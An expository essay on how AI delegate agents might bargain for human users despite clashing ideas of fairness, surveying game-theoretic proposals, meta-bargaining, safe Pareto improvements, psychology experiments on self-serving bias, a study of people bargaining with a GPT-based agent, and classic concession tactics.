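The least demanding proposal is an agent that can act on more than one idea of fairness. Stastny and colleagues first tested agents without this ability by having them repeatedly play the matching game whose options pay 4 and 1 or 2 and 2. When an agent trained to maximise the total plays one trained to limit inequality, the first keeps picking 4 and 1, the second keeps picking 2 and 2, and both get nothing. Neither has learned any other way to behave, although neither mistakes the other for a cheat in this game.

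Agents can end up in disagreement even when nobody has chosen conflicting principles for them. Stastny and colleagues also tested a learning method that has no built-in measure of fairness, in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. Separate training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to cooperate when paired. Agents trained this way cooperated reliably in the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. Two companies could therefore train their negotiators in the same way and still end up with agents that disagree, without either company intending it.

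The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In the version proposed, the agent has a list of welfare measures and starts with one of them. If the other player seems to be pursuing a different measure, the agent draws again from its list. It checks for this before it checks for defection, and punishes only when it detects a real defection, so that it doesn't punish a player for having a different idea of fairness.

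The table gives scores from the coin-collecting game, where 0 is mutual punishment and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the measures.

| First player's list | Second player: total only | Second player: equality only | Second player: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the worst pairing, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.91 if the first player becomes flexible and to 0.69 if the second does. Surprisingly, the same clash of principles scores 0.92 with the seats swapped. The game favours one seat, so the value lost to a disagreement depends on which player holds which view. The flexible players also had an easy task, since the researchers wrote a list of two measures that always included the opponent's.

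A flexible agent can get less for its user than a rigid one would, as Ana and Ben's case shows. Suppose each agent could accept either an equal split or a split by hours. If both are flexible and end up at either split with equal chance, Ana expects $45 and Ben $55. If only Ana's agent is flexible, she gets $40. If only Ben's is, she gets $50, and if neither is, both get nothing. Ana's agent should be flexible if there is more than about one chance in nine that Ben's is rigid. But if the developer of Ben's agent expects flexible opponents, they have a reason to remove the equal split from the options it accepts. Stastny and colleagues also found that, in their games, an agent open to both measures ends up following whichever one a rigid opponent insists on.

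The loss is at least limited, because an agent with these two principles on its list never gives Ben more than $60, while an agent that meets every claim halfway has no such limit. A lot then depends on who writes the list and how much its most generous principle concedes.

Stastny and colleagues also prove that no policy design can remove the trade-off. A norm is stable if neither side can gain by departing from it while the other follows it. Ben's agent follows the split by hours, which would give Ana $40. Ana's agent departs from that norm by insisting on an equal split, so if the norm is stable, she can't get more than $40. By the same argument, Ben can't get more than the $50 that Ana's norm offers him. Together they lose at least $10, even if their agents can talk to each other. A policy that does better against such opponents isn't stable, so it can be exploited. Armstrong's scheme,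 in which each side receives what the other thinks it deserves, gives Ana and Ben exactly these maximum amounts, so no unexploitable policy could waste less here.

### Bargaining over the rule

Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might deliberate together about which principle to use. Economists have studied a mechanical version of this, called meta-bargaining, since 1986. Each party proposes a rule for division instead of a particular division, and a fixed procedure then reconciles the two rules. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) credits *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) as the first model of parties who bring different notions of fairness to the same negotiation.

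Van Damme's procedure shrinks the set of possible deals. Each party proposes a rule, and the payoff that rule implies for the party counts as its demand. The procedure removes every deal that gives a party more than it has just demanded. Both parties then apply their rules to the remaining deals, which may produce new demands, and the procedure repeats.

Under the contract that caps Ben's share at $60, Ana's agent proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which divides the money in proportion to the most each person could get. Ben's agent proposes the Nash rule.

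| Stage | Most Ana can get | Most Ben can get | Ana's demand (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Ben's demand (Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $60 | $62.50 | $50 |
| 2 | $62.50 | $50 | $55.56 | $50 |
| 3 | $55.56 | $50 | $52.63 | $50 |
| 4 | $52.63 | $50 | $51.28 | $50 |
| Limit | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |

Ana's agent makes all the concessions because her rule depends on the most she could get, and every cut lowers that figure. Ben's demand never changes because removing deals that the Nash rule wouldn't have chosen doesn't affect its result. This property is the controversial one among Nash's four conditions, and here it gives Ben a kind of bargaining strength. Van Damme proved that the Nash rule is the only one that both parties can propose in every bargaining problem without either having a reason to switch.

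The proof allows only rules that meet Nash's first three conditions and respond in a particular way to aversion to risk. Ben's principle of splitting by hours isn't among them, because it favours him in a symmetrical problem. If his agent proposed that split anyway, in the original case without the cap, the procedure would stall. Ana's demand of $50 and Ben's demand of $60 each rule out only the deals that would give that person more. Both preferred splits survive, so both agents repeat their demands forever. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) presents a different procedure that admits every rule and any number of players, and it also favours Nash's solution. Ben could reasonably complain that the procedure rules out counting hours without taking account of the reasons for it.

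In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, Anbarci and Yi (1992) instead improve the disagreement point at each stage until it reaches the frontier. One way to do this for Ana and Ben is to guarantee each of them the smaller of the amounts the two rules give them. Both rules give Ana at least $40 and Ben at least $50, which leaves $10 in dispute. Splitting the $10 equally would give them $5 each, and splitting it by hours would give Ana $4 and Ben $6, so Ana is guaranteed another $4 and Ben another $5. That leaves $1 in dispute, and repeating the process moves the totals toward $44.44 for Ana and $55.56 for Ben, which together use the full $100.

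The result is attractive, but the procedure is quite dangerous. If Ben's agent proposes a rule that gives him 80%, he ends up with $71.43. If it proposes that he get everything, he gets everything, which is worse for Ana than halving the difference. The banking version is therefore only as safe as the restriction on which rules the agents may propose. If someone has already drawn up a short list of reasonable rules, they have settled much of the disagreement before the agents start.

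The result also depends on the procedure. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's version can waste value and repaired it without changing its conclusions. But *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies a procedure by Chun so that only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every problem. An agent that wants the Nash result and one that wants equal gains can therefore sincerely propose different procedures. They then disagree about procedures instead of shares, which helps only if people find procedures easier to agree on. That may be true when a marketplace sets the procedure for everyone before any particular bonus is at stake.

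### Making the clash cheaper

Another approach reduces the value lost to disagreements about fairness without resolving them. The agents agree in advance that if they clash, they will replace the wasteful outcome with one that is better for both. Otherwise they bargain exactly as before, so the arrangement doesn't change who gives way. Oesterheld and Conitzer named this a safe Pareto improvement, where "safe" means that nobody is worse off, whatever the original strategies were.

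*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would go to war over some territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of winning the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They would need to agree on the odds, but not on who deserves the territory.

Their main example, in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their principals, is closer to delegate agents. The first principal gets 3 from the first slot and 1 from the second, and the second principal's payoffs are the reverse. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and without an agreement both get 0. Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code. If each expects the other to yield to a stubborn opponent, each does best by insisting on its principal's favorite slot, and the meeting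 never happens.

A renegotiation program keeps the stubborn policy as its default but first checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the result is wasteful, it looks up the improvement it would accept, and if the other program names the same one, both carry it out. In every other case it follows the default. Here the programs could agree to replace a failed meeting with the third slot, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0. That is still a poor outcome, since the first slot would give one principal 3 and leave the other no worse off, but reaching it would require one side to concede.

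DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, no player expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate at least up to a floor, which is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, the floor is 1 for each player. For Ana and Ben it is $0, because giving either of them the whole $100 is efficient, so the guarantee is worthless in their case.

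It becomes useful if both agents first rule out any split outside the range between their claims. Ana's worst efficient outcome is then $40, and Ben's is $50. This fits DiGiovanni's description in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, where each side ends up no worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other. Together the two agents collect $90, when they would otherwise have deadlocked at $0.

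Dividing the last $10 as well would give Ben's agent a reason to seek a clash. If Ben got $5 of it, a clash would pay him $55, more than the $50 he would get by conceding. DiGiovanni gives the intuition that an agent avoids bad incentives by accepting only fallbacks that are no better for the other side than conceding completely would be. Yudkowsky's rule is based on the same idea. The 2024 paper also shows that its floor is the best general guarantee available, because there are always beliefs under which the players fail to improve on it, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

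### Does the rescue make each side bolder?

DiGiovanni's objection to the descending lists applies here too, because agents that expect a fallback may make higher demands. With the $40/$50 fallback, Ben still gets $50 if his demand for $60 fails, so the demand is worth trying if there is any chance that Ana's agent will give way. The same applies to Ana, who can hold out for $50 and still get $40 if that fails.

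The rescue can then backfire. Suppose that without it, Ana's agent would have accepted $60 demands 95% of the time, so that the pair lost $5 on average. If the rescue leads her agent never to accept, they lose $10 every time. This can happen even with a "safe" rescue, because safety is defined by comparing outcomes for a given pair of original strategies, and here the rescue has changed the strategies.

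DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might prevent it. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand as it would have if its counterpart had refused the rescue. Foreknowledge independence requires the same demand as if the agent had known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse. Ben's agent meets the first condition if it demands $60 from everybody, whether or not they have signed up, because it expects that most have. But it fails the second if it would have demanded only $50 had it known that Ana's agent would refuse. In that case, the existence of rescues has raised its demand on people who will never benefit from one.

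Ana's and Ben's agents could meet the first condition without reading any code if each deposited a sealed demand before learning whether the other accepts the rescue. The second condition is much harder to meet because it depends on what the agent's developers expected when they trained it or wrote its instructions. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second condition is needed.

Other assumptions in the 2024 proof may not hold in commercial bargaining. It assumes that the players commit simultaneously, can verify how each program would have responded to others, and believe that a counterpart who refuses to renegotiate won't be harsher towards those who offer to. The argument for this belief is that an agent can withdraw its fallback from anyone who bargains harder because of it, which makes bargaining harder self-defeating. DiGiovanni objects that a counterpart may set its demands by a crude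 signal, such as whether an agent uses rescues at all, and that one of the paper's own algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. The two sides may also insist on different rescues, which recreates the original dispute on a smaller scale.

Current models are unlikely to devise a safe Pareto improvement in the middle of a negotiation. DiGiovanni reports that they are mostly poor at reasoning about such improvements, even with substantial background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models make commitments that rule out these improvements later. For now, adding a clause to a marketplace's rules looks more practical than relying on an agent to invent its own.

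### A fair point that threats can't move

None of these ways of recovering lost value accounts for where the demands came from. Suppose Ben could tell the client that Ana was unreliable, which would cost her $40 in future work and cost him nothing. If his agent can make that the consequence of disagreement, the Nash rule gives Ana $30 and Ben $70, since each is then $70 better off than if talks fail. Ben's agent would be applying an impartial rule correctly, and would have gained him $20 from a threat it never carried out.

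*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* looks at this problem in another rule, the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value. For two players who can pass money to each other, the rule starts with an equal split of the largest possible total, then adjusts the shares based on a hypothetical contest in which each player tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Ben wins that contest by $40 and gets half of the margin on top of his $50, so the result is again $30 and $70. If a population adopts the rule, everyone has a reason to acquire new ways of hurting each other, even if nobody ever uses them.

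The ROSE value is meant to avoid this weakness. Under its central theorem, giving players buttons that destroy value doesn't change the payoffs, however strong the buttons are and even if only one player's button works. Ben would then gain nothing from his ability to slander Ana, and the fair point would stay at $50 each.

It can be hard to say what counts as a threat, though. Suppose a baker has made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. Throwing it away gains him nothing, so under the ROSE value it gives him no leverage, and the customer owes him about a cent. He could not stay in business at that price, so they should bargain before he bakes, when he could still save the cost of the ingredients by not baking. The price then has to cover that cost. Ana and Ben have already finished their job, so a rule that considers only what each can still gain or lose ignores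 the hours Ben has put in. His agent should have raised the issue of those hours before the work began.

The ROSE value also leaves some gaps. When the players can't freely transfer their gains, there may be several ROSE points, and the players have to bargain over which to use. They can apply the rule repeatedly to whatever remains in dispute. The stakes shrink each time, but the process never finishes, and one obstinate player can still threaten to ruin the whole deal over the small amount left. Certain conditional threats can also change the result. The more modest, practical lesson is that a delegate agent should work out its fair point from what each side would do for its own benefit if talks failed, and leave out anything the counterpart would do only to cause harm.

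### When the limits are private

So far we have assumed that both agents know what there is to divide. Clifton (2021) points out in *Collaborative game specification* that bargaining can also fail because the parties model their situation differently. Even when they share a model, each side usually keeps its reservation value private, and a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) limits what any policy can then achieve.

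The theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know their own limit and have only a probability distribution for the other's. The distributions are continuous and overlap, so that a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions at once:

- a sale happens whenever the buyer values the goods more than the seller does
- both sides do best by acting on their true limits
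- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- nobody outside the deal puts in money.

In the used bicycle example, the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100. If their agents report these limits and split the difference, the price is $80. If the buyer's agent reports $90 instead, the price falls to $75, saving the buyer $5. To remove this incentive to misreport, the rules must make the price she pays independent of her agent's report, and the simplest way is to charge her the seller's limit, $60. By the same reasoning, the seller should receive the buyer's limit, $100. Both agents can then be honest, but someone else has to supply the missing $40, which is the entire surplus.

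Without that subsidy, agents misreport their limits and some good deals fail. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the price is halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask. In the best-known equilibrium of this game, the buyer bids two-thirds of her limit plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two-thirds of his limit plus $25. A buyer with a limit of $70 bids $55, a seller with a limit of $50 asks for $58.33, and they miss a sale that would have gained them $20 in total. Trade happens only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's.

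This procedure captures about 84% of the possible gains on average, and no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better in this case. A fixed price of $50, which gives nobody a reason to lie, captures 75%. Private information therefore makes some failed deals unavoidable, and a developer who tries to eliminate them by making an agent more generous will mostly transfer money to counterparts that misreport in their own favour.

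The theorem doesn't apply to Ana and Ben if each is known to prefer $40 to nothing, because there are then splits that both would certainly accept. It would apply if Ben might have a private reason to refuse anything below $70, Ana might have one to refuse anything below $45, and neither agent could tell whether a deal was possible.

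## Experiments with people who disagree about what is fair

The theory so far has taken Ana's $50 and Ben's $60 as given. Psychologists have studied how people arrive at such figures, and one experiment closely resembles the freelancers' case. Messick and Sentis (1979; described in Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*) told some people that they had worked 7 hours on a task while someone else had worked 10, and told others the reverse. The 7-hour worker had received $25, and everyone said what the 10-hour worker should get. The average answer was $35.24 among people told they had worked 10 hours and $30.29 among those told they had worked 7.

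Paying both workers the same hourly rate would give the longer worker $35.71, and paying them equally regardless of hours would give $25. The people with longer hours came out very close to the first figure, while those with shorter hours came out about halfway between the two. Nobody was bargaining, so they had no reason to bluff. If Ana resembles these people, she would probably think hours mattered more if she had worked the longer hours.

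### One accident, two forecasts

Psychologists call this tendency self-serving bias. To test whether it makes negotiations fail, Babcock, Loewenstein and their co-authors used a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claims $100,000 from a car driver after an accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knows the other has read them. They have 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes each side submits a sealed bid, and if the bids overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. If they don't, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees and they try again. If they never agree, the driver pays what a real judge awarded after reading the same file. The negotiators don't know that the award was $30,560.

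Before bargaining, each person writes down what settlement they think is fair and what they think the judge awarded. They earn a reward if their guess about the judge's decision is close, so they have no reason to exaggerate it.

In the 1997 study, 49 pairs of business students played the case. Among the 26 pairs that negotiated without special preparation, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Across all pairs, the guesses were $6,562 apart in those that settled and $41,800 apart in those that didn't.

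Even a $41,800 gap between the two sides' predictions need not have prevented a settlement. Suppose the plaintiff expects the judge to award $55,000 and the defendant expects $13,200. Each would pay $25,000 in fees if the case went to the judge, so the plaintiff expects to end up with $30,000 and the defendant expects to pay $38,200 in total. Both should prefer any immediate settlement between those figures. But after one failed round, each has already spent $5,000 on fees and can save only the remaining $20,000. The plaintiff now needs at least $35,000, and the defendant will pay at most $33,200. Two sincere people can therefore lose the chance to settle if they spend the first five minutes testing each other.

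A gap in forecasts could also be a symptom of something else, such as stubbornness, which may lead people both to predict boldly and to bargain hard. In that case, the prediction does no harm by itself. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) addressed this possibility by varying only when participants learned which side they were on. Some learned their roles before reading the file, while others learned them after reading it and making their predictions. The reasoning, as Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, is that it is easier to read information in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate. Pairs who knew their roles from the start reached an impasse more often. Autor also notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis controlled for differences in the two sides' perceptions, which suggests that timing affected impasses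 through those perceptions.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements were again less frequent when people knew their roles first, and the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was substantially smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still call the replication successful. That seems fair about the direction of the effect, but a developer shouldn't expect an effect as large as the original.

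Other evidence links the bias to delay and deadlock. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had people bargain under the threat of a strike costly to both sides. Pairs with more biased views of a fair outcome had longer strikes, and negotiators remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that also found the bias. Its survey asked each side which other districts were comparable to its own, since pay in comparable districts is a natural standard for fair pay. Autor cautions that the answers may have been strategic, that other factors may explain the strikes, and that the study wasn't an experiment. An agent runs a similar risk of bias if it searches for comparable deals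 after learning what its user wants, since it can collect real prices and still end up with a skewed sample.

### Claims that people have earned

Chance decided who was the plaintiff in the lawsuit, but Ben's claim rests on work he has done, and claims based on work may be harder to give up. Suppose the client had promised Ben $72 and Ana $48, in line with their hours, but then had only $100 to pay them. Cutting both promises by the same percentage gives Ben $60 and Ana $40. Cutting both by the same amount gives Ben $62 and Ana $38. Ana could also argue that the promises lapsed when the money ran short, and ask for an equal split.

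In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) studied pairs of bargainers who had earned unequal claims to a sum that then proved too small to pay both. The claims gave nobody a legal right to the money, but they influenced the opening offers, the size of the concessions, the length of the talks and whether the pair agreed at all. Gächter and Riedl describe such a claim as a moral property right. A concession policy that treats slow concessions as a sign of bluffing can therefore misread a counterpart who believes they have earned their share, because they will also concede slowly.

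Earning something doesn't always make people more demanding. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Economists have believed since the 1990s that proposers who earn their role offer less than those who get it by chance. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three experiments, with more than 1,250 participants in all, that failed to reproduce this. This result and Gächter and Riedl's can both be true, because Gächter and Riedl studied claims to part of the money, like Ben's, rather than the right to make the offer.

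### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

The 1997 lawsuit experiment also tested a remedy. After reading the file, 23 of the pairs received a short note with instructions to list the weaknesses in their own case. The note said that disputants often overlook such weaknesses and are then surprised by the judge.

| Average result | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's forecast minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
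| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Five-minute rounds needed | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Legal fees, both sides together | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Listing weaknesses halved the forgone surplus (here, the legal fees) without requiring anyone to agree on a theory of fairness. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have been responding partly to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

In the group's earlier work, warning people about the bias had no effect on their forecasts or on settlement. People who were warned expected their counterpart to be biased but seemed to consider themselves immune. Research reviewed in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) found that an instruction to "be fair and objective" is also ineffective. When Engel and Glöckner offered students €100 for an accurate prediction of a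 court's ruling, those playing prosecutor or defence counsel still favoured their own side in their predictions.

Stark and Milyavsky's own experiment is closer to delegation, because the participants acted for someone else. The researchers randomly assigned 468 law students from twelve American law schools to represent the plaintiff or the defendant in an injury case. The students adopted their client's bias, and did so more strongly if they scored high on a scale that measures how much a person prefers a definite answer to ambiguity. Half of the students listed the weaknesses in their case, which reduced the bias in their predictions of the court's decision, but their judgments of a fair settlement stayed biased.

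One possible explanation is that a forecast, unlike a fairness judgment, can be checked against what the court decides. A lawyer who admits that a witness is unreliable has to lower her estimate of the award, but she can still believe that her client deserves the money. If so, the remedy works better on mistakes than on honest disagreement. It may also work less well outside the laboratory. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, who couldn't reproduce the benefit with practising lawyers in actual cases and suggested that lawyers have more invested in real cases.

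Experience doesn't seem to fix the problem either. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study by Kiser and colleagues of about 2,000 California civil trials, in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had turned down an offer better than the result they got at trial. The mistake cost defendants $1.14 million on average, compared with $43,100 for plaintiffs. Lawyers with more years of practice did no better. These percentages cover only cases that went to trial, where mistaken refusals should be more common than in disputes generally.

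### What the user tells the agent

Ana's agent gets much of its information about the job from Ana, who can give it a one-sided brief without lying. She may remember her late nights better than Ben's, or name comparable projects on which the partners split the fee equally. The agent then argues her case more fluently than she could. Ben's agent has a similarly one-sided brief, and neither agent has reason to doubt that its user is sincere.

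When a delegate interviews its user, it could ask for her target, her limit and the best argument for the other side. It should also ask what she expects to happen and, separately, what she thinks is fair. If Ana expects Ben to accept $50 because the contract says nothing about hours, the agent can check the contract and correct her forecast. She is entitled to her view that $50 is fair, and Stark and Milyavsky's results suggest that a list of weaknesses won't do much to change it.

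A developer could also copy the order that produced more settlements in the 1995 experiment. The developer would give the model the contract and the timesheets with the names removed, ask it to estimate a fair division, and only then tell it that it represents Ana. This is easy to do in software but hard with a human lawyer, who usually hears the client's story first. The replication suggests a modest benefit, but all of these experiments were on people, so a developer would have to test whether the order affects a model.

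If sincere people regularly ask for more than a neutral observer would give them, a $60 demand is weaker evidence of a bluff, and refusing such demands at random loses more good deals. Random refusals are worthwhile only if enough of the counterparts making high demands are opportunists, and self-serving bias makes more of them sincere. This bias isn't a reason for Ana's agent to mark her claim down and accept Ben's, because the evidence that people favour themselves applies to both users.

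### Offers from a machine

Ana's agent may have to make its offer to Ben himself instead of to another agent, and Ben may refuse even if the offer is worth more money than he could get elsewhere. People often reject low offers in ultimatum games, which economists commonly interpret as punishment for unfairness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, told responders the average offer before they decided, and rejections became more likely. A company whose agent gives one customer less than it usually gives others should expect more refusals once customers learn what others were offered.

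In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested whether people treat an AI's offers the same way as a person's. At the University of Osaka, 78 participants, most of them undergraduates, each played ten rounds in which two players divided 100 points. Player 1 made an offer. If Player 2 refused it, Player 2 made a counteroffer, and if Player 1 refused that, Player 1 made a final offer. If Player 2 refused the final offer too, both got nothing. Each earlier refusal multiplied Player 1's eventual payoff by 0.6 and Player 2's by 0.4.

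Two players who cared only about points could work out the result by reasoning backwards from the last stage. In that stage, Player 1 could claim practically everything. To avoid it, Player 2 would have to offer 60 points to Player 1 in the middle stage and keep 40. After the delay, those 40 points are worth only 16 to Player 2, so Player 1 should open by offering 16, but almost nobody did.

In each group, 26 people faced either another person, an AI agent running on GPT-5.4, or the same AI under a different payment rule. Under that rule, participants had a 50% chance of being paid for points that an AI agent had won against someone else. Points conceded to the AI could therefore increase another participant's pay.

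| | Against a person | Against an AI | Against an AI whose points may pay a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds with no deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered the AI less than they offered each other, but they were no more willing to accept an unequal split from it. The AI nearly always opened by offering 40 points. Someone who refused could claim at most 100 points in the next stage, which the delay would reduce to a value of 40, so refusing that offer could not earn them more. People facing the ordinary AI still refused 18 of its 130 opening offers. In every case, they would have ended up with fewer points than they had refused, even if the AI had accepted their counteroffer.

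These rates roughly show what a delegate gains by offering less than half. If refusals ended the talks, an agent that offered 40 of 100 points and met 86% acceptance would average 51.6 points. That is 1.6 more than it would get from an equal split that everyone accepted, but it would lose about one deal in seven. At 97.6% acceptance it would average 58.6, so the gain depends heavily on whether the person sees a human on the other side.

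The jump in acceptance under the special payment rule is the most useful result for a delegate, but it warrants some caution. Fu and colleagues told participants that their pay might depend on the AI agent's earnings, but left them to infer that the points they conceded might count toward someone else's pay. Anyone who thought the rule referred to the AI they were facing had a selfish reason to accept. Most participants said they understood the rule, though many said it hadn't strongly affected their decisions. The groups were small, and each person contributed several of the decisions.

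A delegate acts for a real person, so Ana's agent can honestly tell Ben that Ana also loses out if he refuses an offer. This evidence suggests that telling him so could make him more willing to accept an unequal offer. It wouldn't necessarily make him offer more himself, since people's opening offers were hardly higher when the AI's points could pay someone.

The AI made a mistake of its own as a responder. It refused nearly a fifth of the offers below 50 and then proposed, on average, to give the other player 58 or 59 points. That left 41 or 42 for itself, which were worth only about 17 after the delay. In 40 of its 41 refusals, the original offer was worth more to the AI than its counteroffer would have been if accepted. A delegate that did this would annoy the counterpart and leave its user with less than the offer it had refused.

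Participants reported less anger and disappointment when they bargained with the AI than with a person. They were also marginally more likely to say they had probed for the lowest amount the other side would accept. An AI delegate may therefore meet fewer offended counterparts than a human negotiator would, but more who try to find the least it will accept.

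## Tournaments of programmed negotiators

When the AI in the Osaka experiment refused an offer, it nearly always made a counteroffer worth less to itself than the one it had refused. A rule to accept any offer at least as good for it as its own next proposal would have prevented this. Researchers have written and tested such rules for negotiating programs since the 1990s, and some of the ideas are much older.

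### Who should concede next

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed one such rule in 1930. It compares what each side would lose by accepting the other's proposal with what it would lose if the talks failed:

risk = (value of own proposal − value of the other side's proposal) / (value of own proposal − value of no deal)

If a side's risk is 100%, accepting the other side's proposal would be as bad for it as having no deal, so it loses nothing by holding out. If its risk is near zero, the two proposals are almost equally good for it, so it has little reason to endanger the deal. The side with the lower risk should concede.

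Computer scientists combine this rule with a procedure called the monotonic concession protocol. In each round, both agents make a proposal at the same time. They have a deal if either proposal gives the other side at least what it asked for. Otherwise, each agent must either repeat its proposal or improve it for the other side. If neither agent improves its proposal, the talks fail. Under Zeuthen's rule, each agent opens with its favourite deal. The agent with the lower risk then concedes just enough that the other agent has the lower risk and must concede next.

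Suppose Ana and Ben's client pays only in multiples of $10 and insists that Ana get at least $10 of the bonus and Ben at least $20. That leaves eight possible splits. Each proposal lists Ana's share first.

| Round | Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Ana's risk | Ben's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 / $20 | $10 / $90 | 87.5% | 77.8% | Ben's agent |
| 2 | $80 / $20 | $30 / $70 | 62.5% | 71.4% | Ana's agent |
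| 3 | $60 / $40 | $30 / $70 | 50.0% | 42.9% | Ben's agent |
| 4 | $60 / $40 | $50 / $50 | 16.7% | 20.0% | Ana's agent |
| 5 | $50 / $50 | $50 / $50 | | | Deal |

In the first round, accepting Ben's proposal would cost Ana $70 of the $80 she hopes for, while accepting hers would cost Ben $70 of his $90. Ben's agent therefore concedes. A $10 concession would only make the two risks equal, so it concedes $20.

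The talks end at the Nash solution, the split with the largest product of gains. Suppose Ana's proposal gives her *a*₁ and Ben *b*₁, and Ben's proposal gives them *a*₂ and *b*₂. Ana's risk is 1 − *a*₂/*a*₁ and Ben's is 1 − *b*₁/*b*₂. Ana's risk is lower exactly when *a*₂*b*₂ is greater than *a*₁*b*₁, so the agent whose proposal has the smaller product always concedes. Its new proposal then has a larger product than the other agent's. In the table, the larger of the two products rises from 1,600 to 2,100, 2,400 and finally 2,500, the highest possible.

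Under this rule, an agent gains nothing by inflating its opening claim. If the agents open with their fair points, $50 each for Ana's agent and $40 for Ana and $60 for Ben for Ben's agent, Ana's risk is 20% and Ben's is 16.7%. Ben's agent therefore concedes and he gets $50, just as he did after opening at $90. But the agents must know each other's payoffs to calculate these risks. If Ben's agent can convince Ana's that he has another job worth $20, his risk rises to 25%, Ana's agent concedes, and he gets $60.

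The rule also ignores hours. If Ben's agent sincerely refuses to go below $60, Ana's agent will stand firm too because her risk is higher, and both freelancers will lose the bonus.

### Conceding by the clock

Most negotiators don't know the other side's payoffs. *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes agents designed for that situation. Its example comes from British Telecom, where software agents for departments such as sales, design and legal would bargain to produce a price quote for a customer's network. Each agent has no information about the others' preferences or reasoning, or about whether any deal is possible.

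One family of their rules, or tactics, sets concessions by how much time has passed. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) uses a simplified form for an automated freight broker. By time *t*, which runs from 0 at the start of the talks to 1 at the deadline, the agent has conceded a fraction *t*^(1/*β*) of the distance between its opening demand and its final one. If *β* is 1, it concedes at a steady rate. If *β* is below 1, it holds firm and yields late, a style negotiation researchers call Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for making unions one firm offer. If *β* is above 1, the agent yields early and is called a Conceder.

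Here is what Ana's agent would demand for her if it opened at $80 and were willing to go down to $40.

| Share of time used | Yields late (*β* = 0.25) | Steady (*β* = 1) | Yields early (*β* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80.00 | $80.00 | $80.00 |
| 25% | $79.84 | $70.00 | $51.72 |
| 50% | $77.50 | $60.00 | $46.36 |
| 75% | $67.34 | $50.00 | $42.78 |
| 90% | $53.76 | $44.00 | $41.04 |
| 100% | $40.00 | $40.00 | $40.00 |

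Suppose Ben's agent has the same opening and final demands. If both agents yield early, they agree on $50 each after about 32% of the time has passed. If both yield late, they agree on the same split, but only after 93% of the time has passed. If one yields early and the other late, the late one gets about $58.50 and the early one $41.50. Each agent therefore has a reason to yield late, even though they would reach the same split much sooner if both yielded early.

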